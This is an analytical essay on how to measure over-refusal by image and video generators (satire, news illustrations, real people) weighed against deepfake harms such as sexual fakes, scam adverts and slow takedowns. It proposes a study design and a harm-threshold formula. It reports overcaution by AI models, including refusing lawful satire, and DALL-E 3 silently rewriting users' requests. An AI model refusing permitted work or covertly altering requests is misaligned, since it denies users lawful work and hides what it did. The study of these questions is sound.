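None of these studies measured how often an image or video model refuses satire of a named politician, an illustration for a news story or a scene from a real person's life. Such a study would start with several hundred requests that lawyers in each country agree are lawful there. Each request would have two variants, one with an invented person and one that clearly breaks the law. If the model refuses a request about a real politician but accepts the same request about an invented one, the politician's identity caused the refusal. The unlawful variants would show how much protection the provider gains by being strict. With 400 lawful requests per country, the refusal rate would be accurate to within about five percentage points.

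Testers would also have to check whether the system changes requests without telling the user. Urman and colleagues found that commercial image systems rewrite users' requests before generating an image. When they asked DALL-E 3 for "an opposition politician in Australia", it rewrote the request as a generic politician with neutral features and added the Sydney Opera House and a koala. A satirist who asked for a picture of a minister could likewise get a picture of a stranger and never learn whether a filter had made the change.

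### Why refusals are hard to count

A refused request leaves no public trace. By contrast, the comments that The Future of Free Speech counted had been public before they were deleted, and Urban, Karaganis and Schofield had a public database of notices. Even the user may not learn why a request was refused. Hoag and colleagues received an error code for "content moderation" that did not show whether the system had blocked a name, the whole request or the finished picture.

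Researchers can miss refusals too. In the tests for *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which measured stereotypes in pictures, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. The two models' average bias scores therefore cover different sets of requests. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes this problem in tests that score only the content of answers.

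Appeals have the same gap, because the counter-notice in the NO FAKES bill applies only to posted clips. EU users can also take disputes with platforms to independent bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, and the number of cases they win is some evidence of how often platforms make mistakes. A user whose request the model refuses has no comparable record to contest.

Refusing a request usually does less damage in a single case than removing a clip, because the user can rephrase the request or try another model within minutes, whereas a removed clip may lose its audience for good. Outsiders cannot see refusals, but the provider has logs of them, so it could publish the number of refusals by country and type of request and let independent lawyers check a random sample.

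### The harm that weak rules allow

Victims' losses are hard to count as well, because many people never learn that a fake of them exists. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues reported in 2024 that 2.2% of more than 16,000 people surveyed in ten countries, including Denmark and the United States, had been victims of fake sexual images. At that rate, a country with five million adults would have about 110,000 victims. A few careless answers can inflate such a small percentage. But when the child-safety group Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in 2024, about 6% said someone had made a fake nude of them.

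Women are the main targets of the fakes that researchers find online. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos, of which 96% were pornographic, and the pornographic ones depicted only women. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, found sexual fakes of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women. Weak rules can also reduce political speech if women leave public life to avoid such abuse.

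Fraudulent replicas can cost their victims large sums. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with imitations of senior colleagues. Fraudsters also use celebrities' faces in adverts, and platforms may have a financial reason to remove too few of them. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta banned advertisers only when its systems rated fraud at least 95% likely. Meta projected in internal documents that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, though it called that estimate rough and too broad.

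Removal can be very slow without legal pressure. In an audit published in 2024, Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude pictures on X, then reported half as copyright infringements and half under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others within three weeks. The copyright procedure that worked here also attracts many doubtful notices. The test was small, predates the American 48-hour rule for intimate images, and did not measure how long fraudulent adverts stay up.

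Platforms also often fail to enforce their own rules. *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes* (Davies, 2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe found systematic failures to enforce policies on hate speech. The centre sees only cases that users bring to it, so its findings don't give an overall error rate, but they show that a platform can remove too much of one kind of material and too little of another.

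### Intimate images, adverts and satire

A provider can compare the two mistakes with a simple calculation. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the harm if the provider wrongly allows it, and V the value lost if the provider wrongly refuses it. Refusing does less expected damage when

p × H > (1 − p) × V

or, equivalently, when p is greater than V / (V + H).

For a request to undress a person in a photograph, H is large and V is close to zero. If H is 99 times V, the provider should refuse whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1%. A filter with many false alarms would still be worth using, because a wrongly refused user loses little.

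An advert has more value, but the advertiser can usually prove consent. If an actor has licensed her face, she or her agent can confirm it, so a mistaken refusal only delays the advert. The provider can therefore refuse by default and still allow nearly all honest adverts, if it checks licences quickly.

Satire is different because the satirist cannot expect the minister's permission, and topical jokes lose their value quickly. If wrongly refusing a joke is as bad as wrongly allowing a fake, the provider should refuse only when harm is more likely than not. By that standard, a filter as strict as DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT was on private information would block far too much satire. A visible label reduces H without stopping the clip, but a large one can ruin the joke, as Judge Mendez objected in *Kohls*.
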